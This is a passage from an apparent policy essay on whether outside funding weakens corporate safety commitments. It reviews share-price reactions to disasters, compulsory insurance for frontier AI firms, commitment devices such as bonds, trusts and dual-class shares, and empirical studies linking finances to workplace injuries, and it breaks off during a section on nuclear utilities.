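Researchers usually measure investors' reaction to an accident with an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved without the accident, based on its usual relationship with the wider market, and subtract that from its actual movement. Capelle-Blancard and colleagues reviewed more than 100 such studies. Shares fell by almost 2% on average after news of environmental harm, but the median fall was only 0.6%, because a few disasters caused much larger falls. Their review includes these figures for some of the best-known accidents.

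| Accident | Company | Early fall in its shares | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor, 1979 | General Public Utilities | 10.9% in 20 trading days | Nuclear utilities as a group fell 6.1% |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Union Carbide | 31.5% in a month | No significant loss remained after a year |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Exxon | 6.3% in ten trading days | No significant fall in the first five |
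| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | BP | About 6% in a week | Market value halved within months |
| Fukushima reactors, 2011 | TEPCO | 45.3% in two days | Eleven Japanese power companies fell 15.3% on average |
| Brumadinho dam collapse, 2019 | Vale | About 25% in two trading days | Shares regained their old level by July |

Share prices fall less after less famous accidents, but the losses can still be large. Shares fell by about 1.3% over two days after 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. For these accidents, Laguna and Capelle-Blancard estimated in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* that each casualty cost shareholders $164 million and each toxic release $1 billion. Losses that large would justify heavy spending on prevention. They may rise with the damage partly because of publicity, since Laguna (2009) found in *Unexpected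 Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes* that worse accidents received more news coverage.

Researchers disagree about how long the losses last. Laguna (2010), in *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?*, estimated them at roughly 12% of market value after six months. Carpentier and Suret (2015), in *Stock market and deterrence effect*, studied 161 major accidents reported on the front page of the New York Times and found that the average loss after environmental accidents disappeared within a year. The samples differ, and estimates over long periods are less reliable because many other factors affect share prices. Carpentier and Suret also found that airline accidents and government interventions drove most of the lasting losses. The airline finding fits the argument about customers, since the victims of a crash are mostly passengers and other passengers hear about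 it.

These figures measure only shareholders' losses from an accident. Union Carbide lost about $1 billion in market value after Bhopal, or $250,000 for each person killed, without counting some 200,000 injured. At $164 million per casualty, shareholders would have lost $656 billion from the deaths alone, far more than the $3.5 billion the company had been worth. Vale recovered after more than 250 people died at Brumadinho partly because the disaster reduced the supply of iron ore and raised its price.

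A hoax in 2004 showed that investors were worried about Dow Chemical compensating the victims of the Bhopal gas leak. Dow had bought Union Carbide, whose subsidiary ran the plant, and on the leak's twentieth anniversary two activists posing as Dow representatives told the BBC that the company would clean up the site and pay the victims $12 billion. Dow's shares fell 4%, wiping out $2 billion of its market value, and recovered once the BBC corrected the story.

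### Making companies bear the public's losses

Critics conclude that markets price losses to investors and reflect the public's losses only by accident. People who favour market discipline can accept this and reply that the law can make companies pay for harm to the public, which turns that harm into a loss for investors. Investors react when a company looks likely to pay. In one study of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, shares in 14 oil companies fell significantly only on news of possible punitive damages that insurers would not cover. BP's biggest share-price fall came after the US government called the Deepwater Horizon spill nationally significant and President Obama said BP would have to pay for the clean-up.

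Compulsory insurance, one of Shavell's remedies, can cover the harm that exceeds a company's assets. Take the firm with $1 billion in assets again, ignoring its future profits, and suppose the law makes it insure the other $9 billion of a $10 billion disaster. At a 1% chance of disaster, a fair premium is $90 million. If the insurer can see that the firm has taken the $30 million precaution, the premium drops to $45 million. The firm also saves $5 million on its own expected losses, so the precaution is worth $50 million to it, the same as its value to society. The firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it covers losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Trout cites research on environmental risks in which compulsory cover improved outcomes.

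For frontier AI, Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, ideally from a single specialist insurer that the AI companies own together. A company could not meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, since it would still bear the risk itself. Trout does not expect premiums alone to change companies' behaviour enough, and doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The insurer would also need to set minimum standards, inspect the companies and pay for safety research.

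Selling shares can partly serve the same purpose. Trout judged in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI start-ups, though Anthropic might survive by raising more money. Anthropic's IPO has since raised more than $80 billion, so its shareholders have more to lose, at least until the company spends the money.

Neither private insurance nor issuing new shares would cover a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout suggests that the government could charge companies a premium for risks of that size, since it would probably end up paying for the damage. The premium would have to reflect how careful each company was, and governments have a poor record of setting such prices. US programmes that back up terrorism and nuclear insurance have charged essentially flat rates, which don't reward companies for taking more care.

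## The case that law and control rights decide the outcome

Compulsory insurance has an advantage over a company's own promise because a new investor cannot persuade the company to drop it. Supporters of a third view apply this point to safety commitments generally. They think the source of a company's money matters less than who can enforce a commitment and whose consent the company needs to change it.

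Suppose dropping a promised safety test would be worth $200 million to an investor, and the founders would want $120 million to give up the promise. If the board can drop the test alone, the investor can pay $160 million extra for the same shares, and both sides gain. If a regulator must also agree, the investor cannot buy its consent, though the regulator may still give it.

The table compares seven commitment devices as they usually work in the United States.

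| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What happens in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | The regulator | The regulator, often at the company's request | The condition still applies, but the company may have no money to meet it |
| Contract with a public authority | The authority, in court | Both parties, by agreement | The company may be able to abandon the contract and pay only part of the damages |
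| Loan covenant | The lenders, or a trustee acting for them | The borrower and a majority of the lenders | Lenders must wait while the company reorganises |
| Money set aside in advance | The authority entitled to the money | The authority, within the law | The money is normally beyond other creditors' reach |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders, by vote | A reorganisation plan can replace the charter |
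| Shares with extra votes | The holders of those shares | Usually the same holders | A reorganisation plan can cancel the shares |
| Trust or foundation that elects directors | The trustees and, for a charity, a state attorney general | Whoever the founding documents name, sometimes with a court's approval | The trust survives, but the shares it votes may be worthless |

### Licences, contracts and loan covenants

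A licence condition applies whoever owns the company, so it still applies after a funding round. A company that is short of money has to meet the condition, persuade the regulator to relax it, or breach it and risk being caught. Some regulators, including those that license nuclear reactors, also check whether the owner can afford to operate safely. US bankruptcy law freezes most creditors' claims while a company reorganises, but it lets regulators keep protecting public health and safety. But if a regulator orders a bankrupt company to repair a dam, nobody may be able to pay for the work.

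A contract with a public authority also survives a change of investors, because the new investors cannot cancel it without the authority's agreement. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Israel's competition authority approved the deal with conditions. Twenty-two years later, it told Unilever that a decision by Ben & Jerry's board appeared to breach them, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). But a new government may agree to relax terms that an earlier one negotiated.

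Lenders can enforce a loan covenant quickly, because they can demand early repayment if the borrower breaks it. But they care about being repaid, and may waive a safety covenant for a fee. Suppose a plant would lose $60 million of revenue by closing for a promised inspection. If the lenders expect to be repaid anyway, they may accept $5 million to waive the inspection. The borrower can also escape the covenant without breaking it, by repaying the loan with money from a new lender that doesn't require inspections.

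### Money that leaves the company early

A company can pay for a future duty while it still has money. It may put cash in escrow, where a neutral party holds it until the work is done, or build up a decommissioning fund to dismantle a plant when it closes. It can also buy a surety bond, a guarantee from another firm to pay if the company does not. New investors cannot easily spend this money on growth, because the company no longer controls it. People have proposed similar arrangements for removing dead satellites from orbit.

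US coal mining shows how much the form of the guarantee matters. Coal companies must restore the land they mine and remain liable for five to ten years after new vegetation has taken hold. Regulators require a bond to cover the cost, but federal law allowed some companies to offer a self-bond, a guarantee based on the company's own finances. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the practice. Regulators held about $10.2 billion in surety bonds, collateral and self-bonds, according to EPOnline's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018).

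Self-bonds gave regulators little protection when coal companies went bankrupt. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that Peabody Energy, Alpha Natural Resources and Arch Coal had $2.2 billion in self-bonds when they filed for bankruptcy, all within 13 months. According to figures from the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, the three companies then made deals promising Wyoming a combined $269 million against $1.69 billion of clean-up liabilities, or about 16%.

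The companies could also threaten regulators. As the think tank Carbon Tracker explained, a bankrupt miner could argue that without self-bonding it would have to liquidate and leave taxpayers with the clean-up. Regulators still pushed for firmer guarantees, and some companies acted before they had to. By March 2017, Arch and Alpha had replaced self-bonds as they left bankruptcy, and Peabody had said it would do the same, according to the advocacy group Sightline Institute (2017). However, Alpha's 2016 deal replaced its self-bonds in Wyoming but kept them for former mines in West Virginia.

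Better guarantees have limits too. Officials and others in the field told GAO that regulators struggle to get extra money for unexpected costs, such as treating polluted water for many years. Regulators also found it hard to judge whether some surety companies were financially sound.

A company's finances still matter, because a surety asks more of a customer that looks likely to fail. Suppose a miner has $150 million in cash and must restore land at a cost of $400 million. In good times it pays a surety 1.5% a year, or $6 million, for a bond covering that work. When coal prices fall, the surety demands collateral worth half the bond, or $200 million. The miner cannot raise that much, so the regulator must either close the mine or accept a weaker guarantee. The regulator would have avoided this choice if it had required the collateral while the miner could afford it.

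### Public benefit status and extra votes

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed the theory of amoral drift to explain why companies listed on the stock market lose their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes how it works. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10, and a bidder who would drop its safety promise offers $11. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would give up $5,000 to keep the promise, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing the bid is therefore worth 50 cents to the shareholder on average, while selling gains $1,000. Many shareholders reason this way and sell, even if most of them would rather keep the promise. A board that wants to prevent such a bid may drop the promise itself.

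Hart and Zingales suggest putting the commitment in the charter, giving some shares extra votes, or appointing a board that shareholders cannot easily replace. Extra votes let a founder raise a lot of money before losing control. A founder with 20 million ten-vote shares has 71% of the votes if outsiders own 80 million one-vote shares. If the company then sells another 120 million one-vote shares, the founder owns only 9% of the company but still has half the votes.

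The founder can also use those votes to abandon the commitment. The shoemaker Allbirds was a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose was environmental conservation. It had once been worth more than $4 billion but was days from closing in April 2026 when it announced a move into AI computing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026). The company planned to sell its shoe business, arranged to borrow up to $50 million through notes convertible into shares, and asked shareholders to end its public benefit status.

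The change needed two-thirds of all the votes. Figures in Allbirds' *Notice of Special Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) show that Class B shares, with ten votes each, made up 29% of the shares and about 80% of the votes. Class B holders could have passed the change without any other shareholder's support. It passed by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). No regulator, court or trustee had to approve the decision to drop the mission.

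The directors considered how public benefit status might affect the company's "financing flexibility", which fits the view that investors weaken commitments. But the new lenders may never have asked the company to drop that status. The borrowing and the charter vote did not depend on each other, and the company had spent some of the money on Nvidia chips before the vote. The directors also had a simpler reason to drop the status, since renting out chips has little to do with conservation.

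### Boards that choose their own successors

A trust or self-electing board is meant to stop shareholders from overriding the promise. Ben & Jerry's tried this when Unilever bought it. Nine of the eleven board seats went to independent directors who chose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could remove one of them. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and could block uses of the brand that it reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finances and operations.

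The arrangement lasted about 20 years without a public fight. The board later said it had persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021 the company announced it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board considered sales in Israeli-occupied territory inconsistent with the company's values. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever shares. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, although it also reported disappointing results at about the same time.

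Unilever still controlled enough of the business to override the decision. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit with the licensee by permanently transferring the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The board sued, settled and sued again in 2024. In 2025, after a dispute over an audit, Unilever stopped paying about $5 million a year to the charitable foundation that the board supported.

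Unilever then moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independents resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the board's lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026), but claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

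Fried and Reiter conclude that the board hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. They think the board went beyond the mission the contract protected, but the directors said the decision fell within their responsibility. Fried had been an expert witness in a related arbitration. Whoever was right, the directors had a veto on paper, while Unilever had the staff, the cash and the power to sell the Israeli rights, and going to court took years. The case is less informative about funding rounds, because Ben & Jerry's had a single owner and was not raising money.

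Control by a trust or foundation has lasted at other companies. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school, has about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which protects the company from takeovers. But both controllers rely on company profits to fund their work, so they seldom have reason to side against other shareholders. Fried and Reiter found only three companies where self-appointed guardians could override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

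### Can the people with the money rewrite the rules?

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that formal control of a company can give little actual power if someone else controls what the company needs. Investors can withhold the next round of funding, a supplier can withhold computing power, and founders can leave with their expertise. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if they think the company will otherwise fail. They may also know too little about the technology to overrule the people who built it.

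Staff and suppliers can apply the same pressure if they own shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls them superstakeholders, because they have large claims on future profits and the company cannot easily replace them. In 2023, OpenAI's board, which answered to no investor, dismissed the chief executive. It reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

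Supporters of the third view can reply that these cases involve devices a company or its owner could change or get around without outside permission. Investors can threaten to stop funding a mine, but only the state can release the mine's clean-up bond. OpenAI's nonprofit origins gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say over its restructuring, which, as Fried and Reiter note, made it harder to reduce the nonprofit's power. Investors who know they cannot remove a condition will account for it in the price they pay, so they have less to gain from bargaining over it later.

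The Wyoming deals show the limits of this reply, because regulators also worry about jobs, tax revenue and the cost of a sudden closure. Requiring a regulator's consent makes a promise harder to drop, but the regulator may still give it. Strong commitment devices can also cost a company money at the start. Weiss warns that unusual structures may drive away the investors and staff that a careful company needs. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose a board that investors can never remove. Anthropic's investors, for example, can end its trust's powers with a large enough majority. An industry-wide legal requirement avoids part of this problem, since a company cannot attract investors by refusing to adopt it.

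### Four questions on which the views differ

People who think investors weaken safety commitments and people who think investors strengthen them both expect a company that is short of money to neglect safety, so evidence of such neglect cannot settle their disagreement. It is more useful to look at what companies do after they raise the money, and whether they behave differently when an outsider can enforce their safety commitments.

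| Question | Outside money weakens commitments | Outside money strengthens commitments | Law and control rights decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a shortage of money reduce safety? | Yes, because delay costs a poor company more | Yes, and raising money helps to repair the damage | Mainly where the company can cut safety work without permission |
| Does a deadline set by investors reduce it? | Yes, especially when cash is about to run out | Less so, because investors who would lose from an accident will accept a delay | Only if the company can skip the work and still launch |
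| Who pays for long-term duties when funding ends? | Usually the public, because the company spent its money on growth | Investors and insurers, if they planned for the cost | Whoever had to set money aside in advance, or else the public |
| Do written commitments loosen as rounds grow? | Yes, as investors gain influence | No, because larger investors want more assurance | Those that management can change alone may loosen, while those that need outside consent mostly hold |

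## What studies across industries found about money and safety

Most of the statistical evidence on money and safety concerns workplace injuries. Many US employers must log every injury that needs more than first aid, so economists can match the logs with company accounts. This is only indirect evidence about harm to outsiders, because a company pays for some of the harm to its own workers through higher wages, insurance premiums and lost working time, but may pay nothing for harm to strangers.

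The studies also tend to mix three effects. A company may lack the cash for a precaution it wants. Its managers may have the cash but need to report better financial results by a certain date. Or its product may be selling so well that stopping work for training costs more than usual. New money from investors would not help equally in each case.

| Effect | Why safety suffers | What new money would probably do |
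|---|---|---|
| Too little cash | The company cannot pay for a precaution that is worth its cost | Improve safety, because the company can now buy the precaution |
| Pressure to meet a target | Managers neglect work that does not count towards the target | Help little if the money comes with another target |
| High demand | Each hour spent on safety loses more sales | Help little, or do harm if it pays for faster growth |

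### Injuries at companies short of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 25,380 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. The average workplace had 353 employees and about four injuries a year per 100 employees. The sample leaves out regulated utilities and companies without published accounts, so the results may not apply to reactor owners or young start-ups.

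Cohn and Wardlaw first compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between workplaces, such as heavy machinery, could not explain the results. When the parent company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, a typical amount of variation, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that caused at least a day of missed work were 6.5% higher. Higher injuries did not predict higher debt later, which makes it less likely that the cost of injuries led companies to borrow. But a bad manager could both run up debt and neglect safety, and Cohn and Wardlaw do not regard this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. The amount of cash a company held made no clear difference to injuries once they compared each workplace with itself.

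The researchers then looked for events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. The credit crunch of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt coming due. Swings in the oil price changed the income of oil producers, some of which also owned workplaces outside the oil industry.

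| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injuries for a large change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those whose owners had foreign profits | 8.7% fewer when cash rose | Result is less certain when the comparison stays within industries |
| Credit crunch, 2007–2008 | Those whose owners had much debt due within a year | 11.9% more when cash fell | Injury trends already differed before the crunch |
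| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer when cash rose | Only 150 workplaces and 19 companies |

The large change in the table equals 14.6% of a company's assets, which is a gain or loss of $146 million in a year for a company with $1 billion in assets. The actual events were smaller. The tax holiday was worth at most about 4% of assets to the companies that benefited, and their injury rates fell by roughly 2.4%. More cash seems to make workplaces modestly safer. Injury rates fell more at heavily indebted companies, and a hidden factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three events.

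Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's market value was 6.1% lower for each typical rise in its injury rate, which implies a cost of about $99,000 per injury. If injuries cost shareholders that much, many of the safety cuts were bad for them too. That fits better with companies cutting safety because they lacked money than because their owners gained from it. But bad management may explain both the injuries and the lower values, and the cost estimate depends on many assumptions.

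Tax increases are another way to test how money affects safety, because they take cash from a company whatever its safety record. The working paper *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) compares workplaces on either side of state borders when one state changed its corporate tax rate. Injury rates rose by 9.4% after a tax increase, or by 6% in a looser comparison with states that had not changed their rates. Tax cuts had no matching effect, although injuries fell after the 2004 tax holiday. Companies may cut back on safety quickly when they lose money but spend extra money on something else.

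The average tax increase in that study was only 0.8 percentage points. A company with $50 million of taxable profit in the state would have paid an extra $400,000, which seems too little to explain such a large rise in injuries. The rise was greatest at companies that were barely meeting analysts' profit forecasts, so pressure to meet those forecasts may explain part of it.

Cohn and Wardlaw's review of earlier research includes a few studies of harm to customers and the public. Like Rose, a team led by Georges Dionne found that less profitable airlines had more serious accidents. Debt made a difference only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Trucking companies with lower share valuations had more violations at roadside inspections, and companies with more debt recalled more products. In China, coal-mining companies with more debt had more deaths. Most of these studies cover a single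 industry, and most cannot rule out that poor management caused both the financial trouble and the safety problems.

### When business is good

If cash makes companies safer, injuries should fall when business is good. But national injury rates tend to rise in economic booms. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, explained this with a simple model. A mine chooses how much to produce and how much safety equipment to buy so as to maximise

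*pq* − *κA*(*q*, *T*, *E*) − *RE*

Here *p* is the price of the metal, *q* is output, *A* is the number of accidents and *κ* is the cost of each accident to the mine. *T* is safety training, *E* is safety equipment and *R* is the cost of financing each unit of equipment. Faster production causes more accidents, while training and equipment prevent them. Training takes miners away from production, so a mine does less training when it produces more.

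A higher metal price encourages the mine to produce more and train less, which causes accidents. But it also improves the mine's finances, which lowers *R* and lets the mine buy more equipment. Extra cash from elsewhere lowers *R* without making the metal more valuable, so the mine buys equipment but has no reason to speed up. The model therefore predicts that cash alone reduces accidents, while a price rise could increase or reduce them.

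Charles and colleagues studied how metal prices affected safety at US mines producing 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. World markets set the prices of these metals, and no single US mine produces enough to affect them. When a metal's price rose by 1%, its mines increased working hours by 0.33% in the next quarter and had 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker. A 20% price rise would therefore mean about 3% more injuries per worker. Violations of safety rules also rose, including some that inspectors blamed on serious negligence by the mine's operator.

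Injuries rose among experienced miners too, so the increase did not come only from mines hiring more new miners in a boom, who are more likely to get hurt. Serious injuries, which are hard to hide, also increased, so the whole rise cannot be explained by workers being more willing to report injuries in good times.

To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a copper mine and the gold price rises, it can spend some of the extra income at the copper mine, where an hour of production is worth no more than before. Injuries fell at mines like the copper mine in this example.

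A growing venture often raises money just as its orders surge, because investors are most willing to invest when demand for the product is high. The new money could then make the company safer while the surge in orders makes it less safe. A study that only compared safety before and after funding rounds would measure just the net effect.

### Companies that only just meet forecasts

Stock-market analysts forecast the profits that listed companies will report each quarter, and missing a forecast can lower a company's share price. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Caskey and Ozel, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). A company that just meets its forecast is more likely than others to have strained to do so.

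Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at companies that just met their earnings forecasts with those at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. They used data from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to a summary by The Pump Handle, a public-health blog. Injury rates were about 12% higher at the companies that just met their forecasts, with estimates ranging from 5% to 15%. One in 24 workers at these companies was injured each year, compared with one in 27 at the others.

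Companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than companies that narrowly met them, a difference that a shortage of cash alone would not explain. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending that managers can easily postpone, a category that includes training and maintenance. Stein's model predicts cuts of this kind. High demand could explain part of the heavier workloads, but not the cuts.

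The link was weaker where someone other than managers could penalise unsafe work. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were 6.4% lower where unions were stronger and 4.8% lower in states where employers paid more for workers' compensation insurance. They were also lower at companies with more government contracts, which an unsafe company can lose. These differences support the view that law and control rights matter, although unionised companies and government contractors may also differ in other ways.

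Analysts may also protect workers. Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries. The link was strongest at companies with weak internal oversight and in industries with few union members. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts followed the company. The two findings are compatible, since close scrutiny could improve safety in most quarters while managers are still tempted to cut corners over a narrowly missed forecast.

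A quarterly profit forecast is the closest equivalent in these data to a start-up's funding milestone. However, a listed company usually survives a missed forecast, while a start-up that misses a milestone may run out of money. A start-up's investors also meet its managers regularly and may learn why it missed a milestone, which shareholders of a listed company seldom can.

### Leaving the stock market and joining it

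In a private-equity buyout, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) compared workplaces of listed US companies bought out between 1997 and 2007 with similar-sized workplaces in the same industry. From the four years before the buyout to the four years after it, injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% more at the bought-out workplaces. This contradicts critics, who expect the new owners to squeeze workers, and differs from Cohn and Wardlaw's findings on debt, which suggest that injuries should rise.

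Injuries began to fall in the second year after the buyout, which is plausible if new working practices take time to have an effect. Unannounced safety inspections also became less likely to find violations, so underreporting alone cannot explain the fall. Closing dangerous sites cannot explain it alone either, because employment fell by about 13% but the job losses were concentrated in safer workplaces.

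The buyouts separate the effects of debt from those of other investor influence. Injuries fell less after buyouts that left companies with more debt, consistent with Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier results. Since injuries still fell, something else about the new owners must have outweighed the debt. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the owners collected more data on daily operations and sometimes accepted lower profits for two years, a "luxury" that one executive thought listed companies lacked. People who work in private equity have a reason to favor this explanation, but injuries fell most at companies that had previously shown signs of short-term pressure, such as flattering financial accounts and shareholders who traded often.

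Buyouts of companies that were already private brought no detectable change in injuries, which also fits the idea that leaving the stock market mattered. But the sample of private companies was small and may have been too small to show a modest effect. Private-equity firms may also prefer to buy companies whose operations are easy to improve.

Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied private US coal mines that came under publicly traded owners, either because a listed company bought them or because their owner sold shares in an IPO. They compared the same mines under both kinds of owner, so the geology and mining method stayed the same. Their sample covered 4,257 mines.

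Mines produced 13% more coal per working hour when publicly traded companies owned them. Safety violations that inspectors rated more likely to cause an accident did not increase significantly, but those rated unlikely to cause one rose by 57%. Although such violations seldom cause accidents, the largest differences involved hazards that inspectors thought could have the worst consequences. Deaths rose by almost 0.1 per mine per year, compared with a sample average of 0.022.

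The increase in deaths is very large, but deaths are so rare that a few at mines that changed hands could strongly affect it. Listed companies may also have bought mines they expected to work harder. However, violations were not rising steadily before the ownership changed, and the increase was concentrated in the mines whose productivity grew most.

The differences between public and private owners appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management in those years, so managers push for output to protect their jobs. This is compatible with the finding that high prices raise injuries at metal mines, because Charles and colleagues measured how injuries changed with the price, while Gilje and Wittry compared public and private owners facing the same price.

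Regulation mattered too. When the government closed or moved inspection offices, leaving some mines much farther from their inspectors, violations and productivity rose at mines owned by listed companies but not at privately owned ones. Disclosure may also improve safety. Gilje and Wittry cite research by Christensen and colleagues on a US law that required listed mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports. Safety then improved and output per worker fell, even though the records had already been public.

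Together, the studies of buyouts and coal mines suggest that an owner's ability to observe managers affects safety. Private-equity firms and local mine owners can see what happens on site, while scattered shareholders mostly see profits. Most private start-ups have investors on the board, so they are more like the first group. But those investors often want to sell within a few years, and would then judge managers by whatever the next buyer will pay for.

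### When lenders gain power

Many covenants set a minimum for the borrower's net worth, or for the ratio of its short-term assets to its short-term debts. If a company falls below the minimum, its lenders gain power over it, even if it has missed no payments. Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023) used this minimum to study what lenders do with that power in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*. If the minimum net worth is $100 million, a company worth $103 million and one worth $97 million are probably much alike, but only the second must negotiate with its lenders.

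Chatterjee and colleagues studied 2,049 US companies between 2000 and 2017. In the year after a breach, companies had 22% more recorded violations of workplace safety law, or about seven more per 100 companies. The increase was 25% among companies within 20% of the cut-off on either side. It was concentrated in companies that already had heavy debts or no credit rating, and there was no significant increase where union membership was highest.

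This result is evidence against the hope that lenders will protect safety to protect their money. However, the covenants in this study covered only the company's accounts, not its safety. After a breach, lenders can charge more interest, reduce the available credit, or press the company to cut costs and staff. The study cannot fully separate the effects of the lenders' demands from those of the cash shortage that their terms create.

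Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the study's sample was small and that it did not compare the same workplaces over time. They also suggest that a company short of money may make cuts that injure workers without breaking any rule. That would not explain why Chatterjee and colleagues got different results, because both studies counted violations. The results may differ because the studies compared different things. Owing a lot may make managers careful, while breaching the terms of a loan forces sudden cuts.

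### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

Workplace injuries are much easier to study than disasters because they are far more common. A hundred workplaces of the average size in Cohn and Wardlaw's data would have about 1,460 injuries a year, so a 10% increase would add 146 and soon be visible. If each of 100 plants had a 0.1% chance of a disaster each year and cost-cutting doubled it to 0.2%, the expected number of disasters over ten years would rise from one to two. But there would be a 26% chance of two or more disasters without the cuts and a 41% chance of one or none with them, so ten years of records would reveal very little about the effect of the cuts.

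Injury rates are often a poor stand-in for the risk of disaster, because the precautions that prevent injuries often do not prevent disasters. After a fatal collision, the aluminium company Alcoa limited forklift trucks on one factory floor to four miles an hour, a rule that prevents collisions but would not stop a chemical plant from exploding. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. Cohn and colleagues cite investigators' finding that managers under pressure to cut costs had dropped the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years. The refinery had a low rate of ordinary injuries, and the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP had been wrong to treat this as a sign that the plant was safe.

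Gilje and Wittry's study of coal mines found the same gap in a larger sample. When they compared the same mines under public and private ownership, injury rates did not differ significantly, but deaths and violations linked to unlikely accidents were higher under public ownership. Someone who looked only at injury rates would have missed this difference.

Injury studies could understate how far a shortage of money raises the risk of disaster. Managers who cut everyday safety soon see injuries, lost shifts and higher insurance premiums, and learn that it was a mistake, but a cut to precautions against a rare disaster usually saves money every year with no visible consequence. However, regulators often watch for disasters more closely than for sprains and falls, as they do at nuclear plants, where a company that needs to save money may find it easier to cut everyday precautions.

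## Nuclear utilities: construction debt, Three Mile Island and the search for a link between finances and safety

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let US regulators ask whether a company could afford the reactor it wanted to build. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy had worried that an owner short of money might take shortcuts in construction, according to Hendrickson, Mullen and Carr's *Financial Qualifications Review of Applicants for Nuclear Power Plant Construction Permits* (1988). The industry offers a good test of that worry because it now has detailed safety records and critics have linked the Three Mile Island accident to a financial deadline.

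### How utilities paid for reactors

Investor-owned utilities built most US reactors. They paid for construction with bonds, new shares, short-term loans and their own earnings. State commissions set the utilities' prices, and in Pennsylvania a utility could not charge customers for a plant until the commission judged it "used and useful". Until then, the utility added the cost of financing construction to the plant's recorded cost, so that customers would repay it later. It also reported these additions as income, although it had received no cash.

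The additions stopped when the utility declared the plant in commercial operation, on a date it chose, but prices did not rise until the commission raised them. Suppose a plant has cost $800 million and its investors require 10% a year. During construction the utility adds $80 million a year to the sum it will later recover. If it declares the plant open seven months before the commission raises prices, it loses about $47 million in additions and must also cover the plant's running costs.

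A utility therefore wanted the declaration to come just before a price rise. Opening too early was also risky because, if the plant then broke down, shareholders might have to pay for repairs that would otherwise have gone into its recorded cost. Rogovin and Frampton, in *Three Mile Island*, the 1980 report of an inquiry that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up after the accident, called the additions a "safe harbor" that utilities were reluctant to leave. Federal accounting rules, however, discouraged delay by requiring a utility to justify any test period longer than 120 days.

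In the late 1960s and the 1970s, utilities' finances weakened as inflation and interest rates rose, fuel became more expensive, and they borrowed heavily to build new plants. The figures below come from Hendrickson and colleagues.

| Investor-owned electric utilities | 1965 | 1975 | 1980 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
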